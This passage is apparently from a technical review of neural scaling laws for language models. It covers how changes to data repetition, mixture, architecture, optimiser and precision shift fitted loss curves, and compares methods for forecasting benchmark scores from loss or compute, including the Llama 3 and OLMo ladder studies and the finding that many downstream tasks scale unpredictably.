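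Researchers have proposed competing explanations for the power law. Liu's *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* attributes part of the loss to networks storing more features than they have dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. This part of the loss is inversely proportional to the network's width. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, which gives an exponent of 1/3, close to the corrected Chinchilla value of 0.35. Another account treats the loss as the sum of many separately learned skills. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) notes that it remains unclear how well such theories apply to large language models. They make it plausible that the curve will continue smoothly, but none guarantees that it will do so at the scale of a planned run.

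### What it means for a curve to move

A change of recipe can affect a constant such as *A* or *B*, an exponent, or the irreducible loss. The consequences for a larger run are very different. The following examples use the corrected Chinchilla law, in which the reducible loss falls as compute to the power −0.178:

- **Constant.** If a new recipe lowers both *A* and *B* by 10%, the reducible loss is 10% lower at every scale. This is worth 1.8 times the compute, for small and large models alike.
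- **Exponent.** Suppose that two recipes perform equally well in a small run, but one has an exponent of 0.188. Its reducible loss is 4.5% lower after a hundredfold increase in compute and 8.8% lower after a 10,000-fold increase.
- **Irreducible loss.** If the fitted floor drops by 0.02 nats, the loss drops by 0.02 nats everywhere. Matching that gain with the old recipe takes about twice the compute at Chinchilla's budget and about seven times at 100 times that budget.

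### Repeating data when fresh text runs out

Hoffmann and colleagues' formula assumes that every token is new. If a developer trains on the same *U* unique tokens several times, the formula predicts too low a loss. One pass through the data is an epoch, and *R* is the number of epochs after the first.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, the largest with 9 billion parameters, and replaced *D* in the formula with an effective amount of data:

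*D*′ = *U* + 15*U*(1 − *e*⁻ᴿᐟ¹⁵).

The number 15 comes from the fit. A similar expression reduces the number of parameters when the model is too large for its unique data. The formula for data gives these values:

| Epochs | Tokens processed | Effective tokens | Average value of a repeated token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2*U* | 1.97*U* | 0.97 |
| 4 | 4*U* | 3.72*U* | 0.91 |
| 8 | 8*U* | 6.59*U* | 0.80 |
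| 16 | 16*U* | 10.5*U* | 0.63 |
| 40 | 40*U* | 14.9*U* | 0.36 |
| No limit | – | 16*U* | 0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues concluded that training on the same data for up to four epochs is nearly as good as training on fresh data, and that returns fade quickly after about 16 epochs. Their model with 8.7 billion parameters had a loss only 0.5% higher after four epochs on 44 billion tokens than after one epoch on 178 billion. But by the corrected Chinchilla law, a 0.5% difference in loss at this size corresponds to roughly a sixth of the compute.

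In this formula, more repetition can be useless but never harmful. Real models can overfit, meaning that they memorise the training text and get worse at predicting new text. The formula clearly underestimated the loss of runs in which this happened, such as those with 44 epochs. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, therefore count repeated tokens in full but add a penalty:

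*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/(*U*(1 + *R*))ᵝ + *PRN*/*U*,

where *P* is a fitted constant. The penalty grows with the number of repeats and with the number of parameters per unique token. In more detailed versions, it grows faster than in proportion to either.

They tested the advice that follows from each law by training the recommended models. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the results were:

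| Law | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, counting repeats as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The top and bottom rows differ by 0.14 nats, far more than the errors in most of the loss forecasts for single-pass training.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens directly, by comparing each repeated run with runs on fresh data. In models with 23 to 361 million parameters, the extra loss compared with the same number of fresh tokens was about

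0.0203 × (*RN*/*U*)¹·⁰⁷ bits per byte.

For a model with 300 million parameters and four epochs, this gives 0.003 bits per byte with 6 billion unique tokens and 0.031 with 600 million. Among the repeated runs that could be compared with a single epoch on the same data, about a quarter ended with a higher loss, which no effective-data formula can represent.

They also calculated the number of epochs at which the average repeated token is worth half a fresh one:

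2.7 × (*D*/*N*)⁰·²⁴.

This is about 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and about 11 at 300, so neither four nor 16 epochs is a universal limit. The formula also helps explain why studies disagree about model size. When every model gets the same unique data, larger models have fewer unique tokens per parameter, so their best number of epochs is lower. It fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to 4 at 2 billion. When unique data grow with the model, the best number hardly changes. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025), a theoretical study of a much simpler model, likewise finds that the value of repetition depends on dataset size.

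Repeating data can change different parts of the loss curve. Suppose that small and large runs all use four epochs and the same number of tokens per parameter. In Muennighoff and colleagues' formula for data, the effective tokens are always 93% of the tokens processed. This has the same effect as raising *B* by about 3%, so the added loss shrinks as the runs grow. In Chai and Xiong's formula, *RN*/*U* is the same for every run, so repetition adds a fixed amount to the loss, and a fitted curve would include it in the irreducible loss. If the unique data stay fixed while the model grows, the added loss grows too, and the curve bends upwards.

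The penalty depends on the rest of the training recipe, especially on weight decay, which discourages memorisation by pulling parameters towards zero during training. Lovelace and colleagues found that ten times the usual weight decay cut *P* by about 70%. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), retuning weight decay, learning rate and number of epochs together lowered the loss of a 257-million-parameter model from 3.88 to 3.42. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) found that the best weight decay was 30 times the usual value. They also found that combining several independently trained models lowered the level that the loss approaches as compute grows on fixed data. This level includes the effect of limited data, so a better recipe can lower it without making the text more predictable.

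Xu and colleagues also found a flaw in the formula's shape. Separate terms for model size and data imply that extra unique data helps small and large models equally, but in their experiments the benefit grew with model size. They put both terms inside one bracket, much as Kaplan and colleagues had done, and fitted the new formula to models trained on 100 to 300 million unique tokens. Its typical error for models trained on 400 million tokens was 0.006, compared with 0.031 for the formula with separate terms. These datasets are very small, so the result is weak evidence about single-pass runs on trillions of tokens.

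### A different mixture, architecture or optimiser

**Data mixture.** Theory and experiments both suggest that new training data can change the exponent. Cagnetta and colleagues predict different exponents for children's stories and encyclopaedia articles, and Bahri and colleagues changed the exponent by adding noise to images. The constants can change too. When Muennighoff and colleagues mixed Python code into English text, the benefit was equivalent to as much as a doubling of the training tokens, even on tests of natural language alone. The irreducible loss depends on the text used to measure it. It should stay roughly the same if developers keep the same held-out text and the new mixture still covers that kind of text, but it changes if they measure the loss on the new mixture.

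The effect of repetition also depends on the mixture. Chai and Xiong found that more predictable text loses its value faster when models repeat it. Going through one part of the data several times before moving to the next raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, even though the total counts were identical. A law that contains only *N*, *U* and *R* cannot reflect these differences in predictability and order.

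**Architecture.** A new architecture often changes mainly the constant. Sharma and Kaplan point out that transformers and LSTMs, an older type of language model, had similar exponents over a wide range of sizes, and their losses differed by a constant factor. Cagnetta and colleagues found compatible data exponents for GPT-2-style and LLaMA-style transformers. They expect this to hold for many deep networks but not for shallow ones, which can't quickly learn to use all the tokens within the horizon.

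There are exceptions. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) studies models that predict the forces between atoms. Some have rotational symmetry built in, and others have to learn it from rotated copies of the data. The advantage of built-in symmetry grew with compute, which suggests a difference in the exponent. Microsoft AI observed that the benefit of a recipe change often shrinks at larger scales, which suggests a difference in the exponent that favors the original recipe.

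**Optimiser.** An optimiser that saves the same fraction of compute at every scale changes only the constant. But developers also have to retune the learning rate, batch size and weight decay, and Porian and colleagues showed that uneven tuning changes the fitted slope. The better setting can also depend on scale. Lovelace and colleagues' law implies that strong weight decay does worse than the usual setting at low compute but better above a budget that can be calculated from the law.

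**Numerical precision.** Precision is the number of bits a computer uses for each number during training. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but rounds off the values. If rounding wasted the same share of every model's capacity, it would raise *A* without changing the exponent. If it prevented the optimiser from making very small improvements, it would put a floor under the loss that extra parameters could not lower. Sharma and Kaplan may have seen such a floor in their teacher–student experiments. The data contained no randomness, yet the power law no longer held for the larger students, and they suspected an optimisation failure, possibly related to precision. Those networks were tiny and were not trained on language, so a developer who changes the precision of a language model has to measure the effect.

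### Formulas that allow a bend

If changes in slope are possible, a forecaster can use a formula that includes them. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws smoothly. With one bend, or "break", the formula is

*y* = *a* + *bx*⁻ᶜ [1 + (*x*/*m*)¹ᐟᶠ]⁻ᵍᶠ,

where *y* is the loss or another measure of error and *x* is the quantity being scaled. The break lies at *m*. Far below it, the square bracket is close to 1 and the exponent is *c*. Far above it, the bracket behaves like (*x*/*m*)⁻ᵍ, so the exponent becomes *c* + *g*. A small *f* makes the break sharp. Each further break adds another bracket and three more constants. The formula can even describe an error that rises for a while before it falls again.

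Caballero and colleagues compared the broken power law with four simpler formulas on published results. It gave the best extrapolation on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks, while no other formula was best on more than 14% of either. They acknowledge that a curve with enough breaks can fit almost anything, so they judged it on points left out of the fit. But in most of their tests, the fitted points already included the region around a break.

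A break beyond the fitted data is a much harder problem. Take *g* = 1, so that the exponent rises by 1 at the break. The table shows how far *y* − *a* lies below the old straight line:

| Position | Gradual break (*f* = 1) | Sharp break (*f* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the way to the break | 20% | Less than 0.0001% |
| Halfway to the break | 33% | 0.01% |
| Twice as far as the break | 67% | 50% |

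A forecaster can detect the gradual break in advance. Halfway to the sharp break, the deviation is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, so the runs so far fit a law with no break as well as they fit one with a break at *m* or at any larger scale.

Caballero and colleagues ran into this limit when they trained transformers to add four-digit numbers. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate accurately only when the fit included runs with at least 720. A broken law can therefore describe a bend that has begun to show, but neither it nor an ordinary power law can rule out a bend between the largest small run and the target. Intermediate runs, such as those Reflection AI used for Beam, narrow the range where an unseen bend could lie.

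### What to measure again

A fitted law is a statement about one recipe over the range in which researchers have tested it. A faster fall in loss from one released model to the next, such as the recent acceleration in OpenAI's series, doesn't by itself break a scaling law, since the models may come from different recipes. A developer who changes the recipe has to find out which parts of the old law still apply:

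| Change | What is likely to move | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| More repetition | A constant or the apparent irreducible loss; the curve bends if unique data stay fixed | Small runs with the target's number of epochs and unique tokens per parameter |
| Data mixture | Exponents and constants; also the irreducible loss if the test text changes | A new grid of sizes and token counts, with the same held-out text as before |
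| Architecture | Usually a constant, sometimes an exponent | Several model sizes, each with its own tuning |
| Optimiser or weight decay | A constant, the repetition penalty or the level reached on fixed data | The best hyperparameters at each size, then the loss |
| Numerical precision | A constant or a floor | Paired runs at high and low precision, up to the largest affordable size |

A check that takes less compute than a whole new grid can show whether the grid is needed. The developer calculates Microsoft AI's compute ratio between the old and new recipes at several well-tuned sizes that span a wide range of compute. If the ratio is the same at every size, the developer can keep the old exponent and irreducible loss and adjust only the constant. If the ratio rises or falls with size, the developer has to fit the law again.

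## From predicted loss to predicted task scores

A developer with an accurate loss forecast still has to turn it into a score on a task, such as a set of science questions. Developers usually use one curve to predict the planned model's loss from its size and amount of training data, then a second curve, fitted to existing models, to convert that loss into a score. Both curves have errors, and the second can magnify the error of the first.

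### Which loss and which score

The loss that connects the two steps can be the ordinary loss on held-out text, but many forecasters use a task loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the task's correct answers. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) calculates this task loss in bits per byte.

One of their tasks is HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday events. A typical question describes a woman trying to bathe a dog that keeps running away, and offers four ways the story could continue. The task loss is the model's loss on the correct continuation. The researchers take the continuation with the lowest loss as the model's answer. Accuracy is the share of questions the model answers correctly.

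Accuracy therefore also depends on the model's loss on the wrong answers. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.80 on the correct continuation and at least 0.90 on the others, so it answers correctly. A second model has a loss of 0.70 on the correct continuation but 0.65 on a wrong one, so it answers incorrectly despite its lower task loss. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies the probability that models give to wrong answers as the reason multiple-choice scores are hard to predict. A curve from task loss to accuracy works only if the probabilities of right and wrong answers change together in a regular way as models improve.

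### Exponential and S-shaped curves

Gadre and colleagues relate the ordinary loss *L* to the average share of wrong answers over many tasks:

error = *m* − *k* exp(−*gL*),

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power of *x*, and *m*, *k* and *g* come from the fit. At a very high loss the error is close to *m*. As the loss falls, the exponential term grows and the error drops. Since exp(*L*) is the perplexity, the formula is also a power law in perplexity.

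For Llama 3 and the model ladders, researchers used an S-shaped curve, also called a sigmoid or logistic curve:

accuracy = *t* − *h* / (1 + exp(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀))).

Here *t* is the ceiling, *h* is the distance from the ceiling down to the score from guessing, *L*₀ is the loss at the midpoint of the curve, and *k* sets how steep it is. When the loss is far above *L*₀, the formula is almost the same as

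accuracy = (*t* − *h*) + *h* exp(−*k*(*L* − *L*₀)),

which is Gadre and colleagues' exponential written for right answers instead of wrong ones. The two forms therefore agree for weak models that have just begun to do better than guessing. They differ for strong models, where the S-curve levels off and the exponential keeps getting steeper.

The curves that Bhagia and colleagues fitted for HellaSwag show how a forecast works. The first gives the task loss,

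*L* = 0.50 + 11.23/*N*⁰·²⁰ + 60.37/*D*⁰·²⁶,

and the second gives the accuracy, with *t* = 0.99, *h* = 0.73, *k* = 12.74 and *L*₀ = 0.77. For a model with 6.89 billion parameters and 3.95 trillion training tokens:

- 6.89 billion to the power 0.20 is about 92.8, and 11.23 / 92.8 = 0.121.
- 3.95 trillion to the power 0.26 is about 1,884, and 60.37 / 1,884 = 0.032.
- The predicted task loss is 0.50 + 0.121 + 0.032 = 0.653 bits per byte.
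- The S-curve turns this into an accuracy of 85.6%.

These constants are rounded, and rounding alone can change the predictions. An exponent of 0.195 also rounds to 0.20, but it gives a loss of 0.668 and an accuracy of 83.4%.

The effect of an error in the predicted loss depends on where the model falls on the S-curve. In every row of the next table, the true loss is 0.02 higher than the forecast.

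| Predicted task loss | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy at the true loss | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 28.0% | 27.6% | −0.4 |
| 0.90 | 37.7% | 35.4% | −2.3 |
| 0.77 | 62.5% | 57.9% | −4.6 |
| 0.66 | 84.6% | 81.4% | −3.2 |
| 0.55 | 94.8% | 93.7% | −1.1 |

The same error in the predicted loss changes the predicted accuracy more than ten times as much at the midpoint of the curve as near the bottom. The slope at the midpoint is *hk*/4, which is 2.3 for HellaSwag. For CommonsenseQA, another common-sense test, it is 0.5, so an error of 0.02 in the loss changes the predicted accuracy by at most 1 point.

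The steep part of the curve is also where a developer is most likely to need the forecast, since a task on which models already score 28% or 95% does little to distinguish two planned models. If all the small models lie on the flat part near guessing, their scores provide little information about where the steep part begins.

### Llama 3 and the ladders

Meta used the two-step method for the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters and took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the small runs used between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 10²² FLOP, so the forecast extrapolated to 3,800 times the compute of the largest small run. Meta first fitted a straight-line relation between training compute and the loss on the correct answers in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. It then fitted an S-curve from that loss to accuracy.

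For the second step, Meta added its older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute than the small runs. They provided data further along the S-curve, so only the first step had to extrapolate all the way from the small runs to the final model. The forecast slightly underestimated the final model's accuracy. Meta reported this result for a single benchmark and gave no error figure.

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on eight tasks. Their "ladder" consists of 16 small models: four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained separately on 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on about 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. Training the whole ladder took 5.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is 3.2% of the compute used for the smaller target and 1.3% of that used for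 the larger.

The researchers fitted the first curve to the final losses of the 16 runs. They fitted the second to about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy from throughout those runs, because points from unfinished and finished runs fell on the same S-curve. They left out the first tenth of each run, which was noisy, and added an artificial point with zero loss and perfect accuracy to keep the curve from taking an implausible shape where they had no data.

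The average error was 3.8 percentage points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.2 for the 13-billion-parameter model. The next table shows where the errors for the smaller model came from. The first three columns of figures give relative errors. The second of these gives the S-curve's error when the researchers supplied the model's true task loss.

| Task | Predicted loss | Accuracy from the true loss | Accuracy from both steps | Both steps, in points |
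|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.3% | 0.3% | 1.3% | 0.6 |
| PIQA | 2.0% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.8 |
| HellaSwag | 0.3% | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.2 |
| Social IQa | 4.3% | 4.7% | 2.0% | 1.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 11.7% | 1.0% | 4.2% | 3.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 1.3% | 8.2% | 10.6% | 5.2 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 8.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 7.0% | 7.6% | 16.9% | 10.4 |

For ARC-Challenge, the two errors pushed the forecast in the same direction and added up. For Social IQa, they partly cancelled, so the final result was good even though both steps were mediocre. CommonsenseQA had one of the largest loss errors, but its shallow curve limited the resulting error in accuracy.

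The choice of intermediate loss affects which tasks are predictable. Bhagia and colleagues also tried the ordinary loss on web text, which cut the prediction error for the smaller target from 16.9% to 1.4% on ARC-Challenge but raised it from 1.4% to 4.5% on HellaSwag. They then tried a loss that takes the wrong answers into account. It predicted accuracy better when they supplied its true value, but it varies so little between models that tiny errors in predicting it matter. On PIQA, a value of 0.69 corresponds to guessing and 0.65 to an accuracy of 83%. For the larger target, a 0.6% error in this loss contributed to a 2.9% error in accuracy.

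A developer can get some warning of a bad forecast before training the target model. Bhagia and colleagues measured how much the task loss fluctuated over the last ten saved versions of their largest ladder model. Across ten tasks, those with larger fluctuations tended to have larger errors in predicted accuracy (a correlation of 0.82). Small question sets were part of the problem. OpenBookQA has only 500 questions, compared with about 14,000 in MMLU.

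Forecasts were also less accurate when the ladder used a smaller share of the target's compute. When that share was only 0.1%, the error on MMLU rose from 1.3% to about 12%. The full ladder also gave larger errors for a 32-billion-parameter model that used more than 200 times the ladder's compute, though the forecasts for HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa stayed within 3 points.

All these results depend on comparing the losses of full answers. Many evaluations instead list the options in the prompt and ask for a letter. Small models only guess in this format, so the ladder models' scores show no trend to extrapolate. Bhagia and colleagues predicted MMLU scores in this format to within half a point, but only by fitting the second step to data from the first half of the smaller target model's training run and the first quarter of the larger one's.

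### Averages over many tasks

Gadre and colleagues predicted the average error rate over 17 tasks instead of the score on each one. They fitted the exponential curve to six models that used 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP in total, about a twentieth of the compute of the 6.9-billion-parameter target. The target was trained on RedPajama, a collection of web pages, books and code, and its average error rate was within a relative 0.05% of the forecast. For the over-trained 1.4-billion-parameter model, the forecast was off by 3.6%.

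The 0.05% was probably partly luck. When the researchers repeated the exercise with the larger model on two other text collections, the errors were 0.14% and 2.94%. The forecasts for individual tasks were far worse:

| Relative error in the predicted error rate | C4 | RedPajama | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 17 tasks | 0.14% | 0.05% | 2.94% |
| ARC-Easy | 29% | 5% | 26% |
| LAMBADA | 15% | 14% | 17% |
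| OpenBookQA | 17% | 8% | 2% |
| HellaSwag | 80% | 26% | 82% |

Forecasts that are too high for some tasks offset forecasts that are too low for others when the scores are averaged. If the errors on 17 tasks were independent and similar in size, the error of the average would be about a quarter of the typical error on one task. An accurate average is useful for comparing recipes, but it is a poor guide to any particular ability.

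The second step also needs larger models than the first. Gadre and colleagues predicted loss from five small runs, but to predict task scores they added a run with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, which accounted for almost 90% of the compute in the fit. Without that run, the prediction error for the RedPajama model rose from 0.05% to 10.64%.

A model with 154 million parameters could also already score at least 10 points better than guessing on each of their 17 tasks. This requirement excluded MMLU, where their models scored close to chance. The result therefore applies to tasks that small models have begun to learn. A later section covers how many tasks scale predictably at all.

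### Predicting scores directly from compute

OpenAI skipped the loss when it forecast GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval programming problems. It used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and fitted

average of −log(pass rate) = *aC*⁻ᵏ,

where the pass rate is the probability that a program written by the model solves the problem. Like the loss, −log(pass rate) is a negative log probability, so it is a natural quantity to fit with a power law.

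OpenAI sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups by difficulty, based on the smaller models' results, and registered its predictions before GPT-4's training finished. The predictions were very accurate for the third-easiest group, the only one OpenAI published a chart for, and almost as accurate for most of the others. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

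The formula averages the logarithms of the pass rates, which gives more weight to problems the model rarely solves. If a model solves one problem half the time and another 2% of the time, its ordinary average pass rate is 26%, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 10%. The logarithm also becomes infinite for a problem the model never solves.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, use almost the same formula for the overall accuracy *Q* on a benchmark:

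−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵃ.

For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing counts as 0 and a perfect score as 1. The formula has only two constants but produces an S-shaped curve. Suppose −log *Q* starts at 3 and halves with every tenfold increase in compute. The rescaled accuracy then rises from 5% to 22%, 47%, 69% and 83%, with the largest gains in the middle.

Researchers at Apple tested the law on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. Their models had up to 17 billion parameters and trained on up to 350 billion tokens, with 20 tokens per parameter. They fitted the law to runs that used at most 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, leaving out any that scored less than 5 points above guessing. They then predicted the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The error averaged 2.0 percentage points, ranging from 0.5 on SciQ (science questions)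 to 5.6 on GSM8K (school maths problems).

A second version replaces compute with separate terms for model size and data, as in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula but without the irreducible term. Its average error was 1.8 points on held-out runs, which included models trained on 160 tokens per parameter. A third version predicts how often a model solves a programming problem at least once in several attempts, and its error on held-out results was 2.8 points.

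Krajewski and colleagues also ran the two-step method on their own data. Its average error was 4.4 points with a straight line in the second step and 4.7 with an S-curve, compared with 1.5 for the direct law. The two-step curves often fitted the smaller models closely but extrapolated badly. The researchers attribute this to errors in the first step that the second step amplifies.

Bhagia and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. When they merged their two steps into one formula, the average error rose above 30 points. The merged formula had seven constants and only 16 data points, since it could not use results from unfinished runs, whereas Krajewski and colleagues fitted two constants to many more finished models. Bhagia and colleagues also extrapolated much further. Their larger target used about 200 times as much compute as the largest run in the ladder, compared with 6.7 times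 in the Apple study. A simple direct law therefore seems better for a short extrapolation from many finished runs, but nobody has compared the two methods fairly over a long one.

The direct law still needs small models that score above chance. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) tries to remove this requirement by giving models varying amounts of help with each question. Even models that score near zero on the original benchmark improve smoothly as the help increases. The method fits accuracy as a function of scale and help, then sets the help to zero to predict a larger model's score on the original questions. An ordinary scaling law fitted to the same models' scores without help made predictions that were too high.

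### Borrowing data from published models

Few researchers can afford to train their own series of models. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used 77 published base models from 21 families. Model families differ widely in how much ability they gain from the same compute, so a single curve from compute to score fits them poorly.

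Their method has three parts:

1. Collect each model's scores on eight standard benchmarks and find the few weighted averages that best summarise them. Three such averages explained about 97% of the variation. The researchers interpret them as general ability, reasoning and programming.
2. Within each family, relate these ability scores to the logarithm of compute. The relation was close to a straight line, but the slope differed between families. Ten times the compute raised the first ability score by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.17 for Pythia.
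3. Fit one S-curve, shared by all families, from the ability scores to the harder task.

The researchers fitted the S-curves to weaker models and used them to predict the scores of stronger ones. On four tasks that earlier work had described as emergent, the typical error was 6 to 11 points, compared with 11 to 35 for curves based on compute. They published their predictions in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The predictions were still accurate. In a separate test with finished chat models, they predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, which tests models on tasks that take many actions, with a typical error of about 1.5 points.

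These predictions start from the stronger model's benchmark scores, so the model must already exist. Developers can use the method to estimate how a finished model will probably do on a test that takes a lot of resources to run, based on its results on tests that take fewer. To forecast an untrained model, a developer would have to predict its ability scores from the compute of earlier models in the same family, which again means extrapolating from few runs. Ruan and colleagues note that the method does not apply directly to pretraining.

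### Extrapolating a run that has started

All the formulas above assume a particular shape for the curve. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small neural network to continue accuracy curves. The training data were 144 published training runs, covering six model sizes and 24 text collections, each with results on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network takes the accuracies measured so far and the probabilities that the current model gives to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. It predicts later accuracies with an uncertainty range.

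The researchers gave the network the first 20% of each test run, and it predicted the rest. Its mean error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for S-curves fitted separately to each task. The S-curves received the true future loss, so they had no error from predicting loss. But they did not receive each run's early accuracies, which were the network's main advantage. A version of the network that used only those accuracies achieved about 90% of the improvement.

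The network also did well on 13 tasks left out of its training. Ranges meant to contain 80% of the true scores contained 77.6% of them. The network correctly predicted which of two runs would end with the higher score on a task 76.6% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the S-curves. All 66 tasks were classification tasks, so the results may not apply to tasks where a model has to write a long answer.

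*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) replaces the loss with other measures of a model's predictions. It tests them by extrapolating accuracy to later points in the training run of OLMo 3 7B. The best method differed between ARC Challenge and ARC Easy, two sets of science questions from the same source. On ARC Challenge, the new measure had a typical error of 2 points, compared with 7 for an S-curve and 13 for an exponential based on the loss. On ARC Easy, the exponential was off by 0.1 points and the new measure by 5.

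The methods also differ in when a developer can use them:

| Method | What it needs from the target model |
|---|---|
| Two-step curves of Gadre and colleagues, Meta, and Bhagia and colleagues | Only its planned size, data or compute |
| Direct laws of OpenAI and of Krajewski and colleagues | Only its planned size, data or compute |
| *Hinted Scaling Laws* | Only its planned scale |
| Ladders for questions answered with a letter | The first quarter to half of its training run |
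| Hu and colleagues' network | Results from an early part of its run, 20% in the tests |
| *Proxy Metrics*, as tested on OLMo 3 | Results from an early part of its run |
| Ruan and colleagues' ability scores | Benchmark scores of the finished model |

Only the methods in the first three rows can help a developer decide whether to start a training run. The others can help the developer decide whether to continue a run, or which expensive tests to perform on the resulting model.

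### When equal loss means equal performance

A two-step forecast assumes that the curve from loss to task performance stays the same for the planned model. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) tested which changes to the training recipe shift a closely related curve, from a model's loss on general text to its loss on the correct answers of nine tasks, including HellaSwag, MMLU and both ARC sets. They measured both losses in bits per byte.

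For each recipe, they collected 200 to 800 saved versions from different points in training and fitted

*y* = *K*(*x* − *Eₓ*)ᵏ + *Eᵧ*,

where *x* is the loss on general text, *y* is the loss on the tasks, and *Eₓ* and *Eᵧ* are their irreducible parts. They then changed one factor at a time and trained again from scratch. If the new models fell on the old curve, the factor didn't affect the relation between the two losses, even if it changed how much compute the models needed to reach a given point on the curve. The study covered more than 6,000 saved versions, from the researchers' own models of about 420 million parameters and from published ones.

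| Factor changed | Effect on the curve |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Large shift |
| Tokenizer | Usually small |
| Architecture | Very small |
| Model size, context length, optimiser settings | Little or none |

Replacing one web collection with another moved the curve substantially, and even removing duplicates from The Pile, a text collection, moved it slightly. But Llama-style transformers and Mamba, which has a very different design, fell on nearly the same curve when trained on the same text. One exception was a group of published models that deviated from the researchers' own models despite having the same data and architecture. The researchers suspect the cause is a difference in how those models share parameters between their first and last layers, but did not test this.

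A developer who changes only the architecture can therefore often keep the second step and refit the first, but one who changes the data has to refit both, because two models with the same loss on general text may have learned different things. In an extreme case, Krajewski and colleagues replaced their mixture of web text, code and mathematics with web text alone. Their law still fitted eight general benchmarks, but the models scored no better than guessing on mathematics and programming. Post-training also adds data, so a curve fitted to base models may not hold for the finished model.

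Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the loss on correct answers rather than accuracy. Their Mamba models followed the fitted curve on ARC Challenge but never did better than guessing. Training on the same data can therefore make task loss predictable while accuracy stays flat, so the developer still needs a reliable curve from task loss to accuracy. Meta took a risk in fitting this curve because it extended the curve with Llama 2 models, which had a different data mixture and tokenizer from Llama 3. Its forecast for ARC Challenge still turned out well, but one benchmark is too little evidence that older models can safely fill in the upper part of the curve for other tasks.

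## How often task predictions fail, and why

Most of the successful task forecasts were for benchmarks on which small models had already begun to improve. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) looked at a wider range of tasks and found that scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 39% of them.

### Eighteen predictable tasks out of 46

Lourie, Hu and Cho trained no models of their own. They reused the results of Gadre and colleagues, who had tested their models on 46 tasks in all. For each task, they plotted the score against the loss on held-out text and sorted the curves into six types:

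| Type | What happens to the score as the loss improves |
|---|---|
| Predictable | It rises, with little variation around the trend |
| Noisy | It rises, but varies greatly around the trend |
| Breakthrough | It stays flat, rises abruptly and then levels off |
| Nonmonotonic | It switches between rising and falling |
| Inverse | It falls |
| Trendless | It stays flat, or varies too much for a trend to be visible |

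Eighteen tasks had predictable curves, and the other 28 fell into the remaining five types. The tasks came from established, widely used benchmarks.

The researchers sorted the curves by eye. They also reported how well Gadre and colleagues' exponential formula fit each task, but set no numerical threshold because they didn't want the result to depend on one formula. Other researchers might therefore classify some borderline curves differently. The 39% is the share of curves with a regular shape, not the share of forecasts that came true. A developer can still make a wrong forecast for a task with a regular curve, or a correct one by luck for a task with an irregular curve.

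### Changes that reverse a conclusion

The choice of held-out text can change which training data look better. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, which also contains code. They measured each model's loss on C4 and on a collection of code in 100 programming languages.

| Task | With loss measured on C4 | With loss measured on code |
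|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Both groups of models follow the same curve | C4 models look much better |
| CoQA (questions about a passage, asked as a conversation) | RedPajama models look better | C4 models look better |

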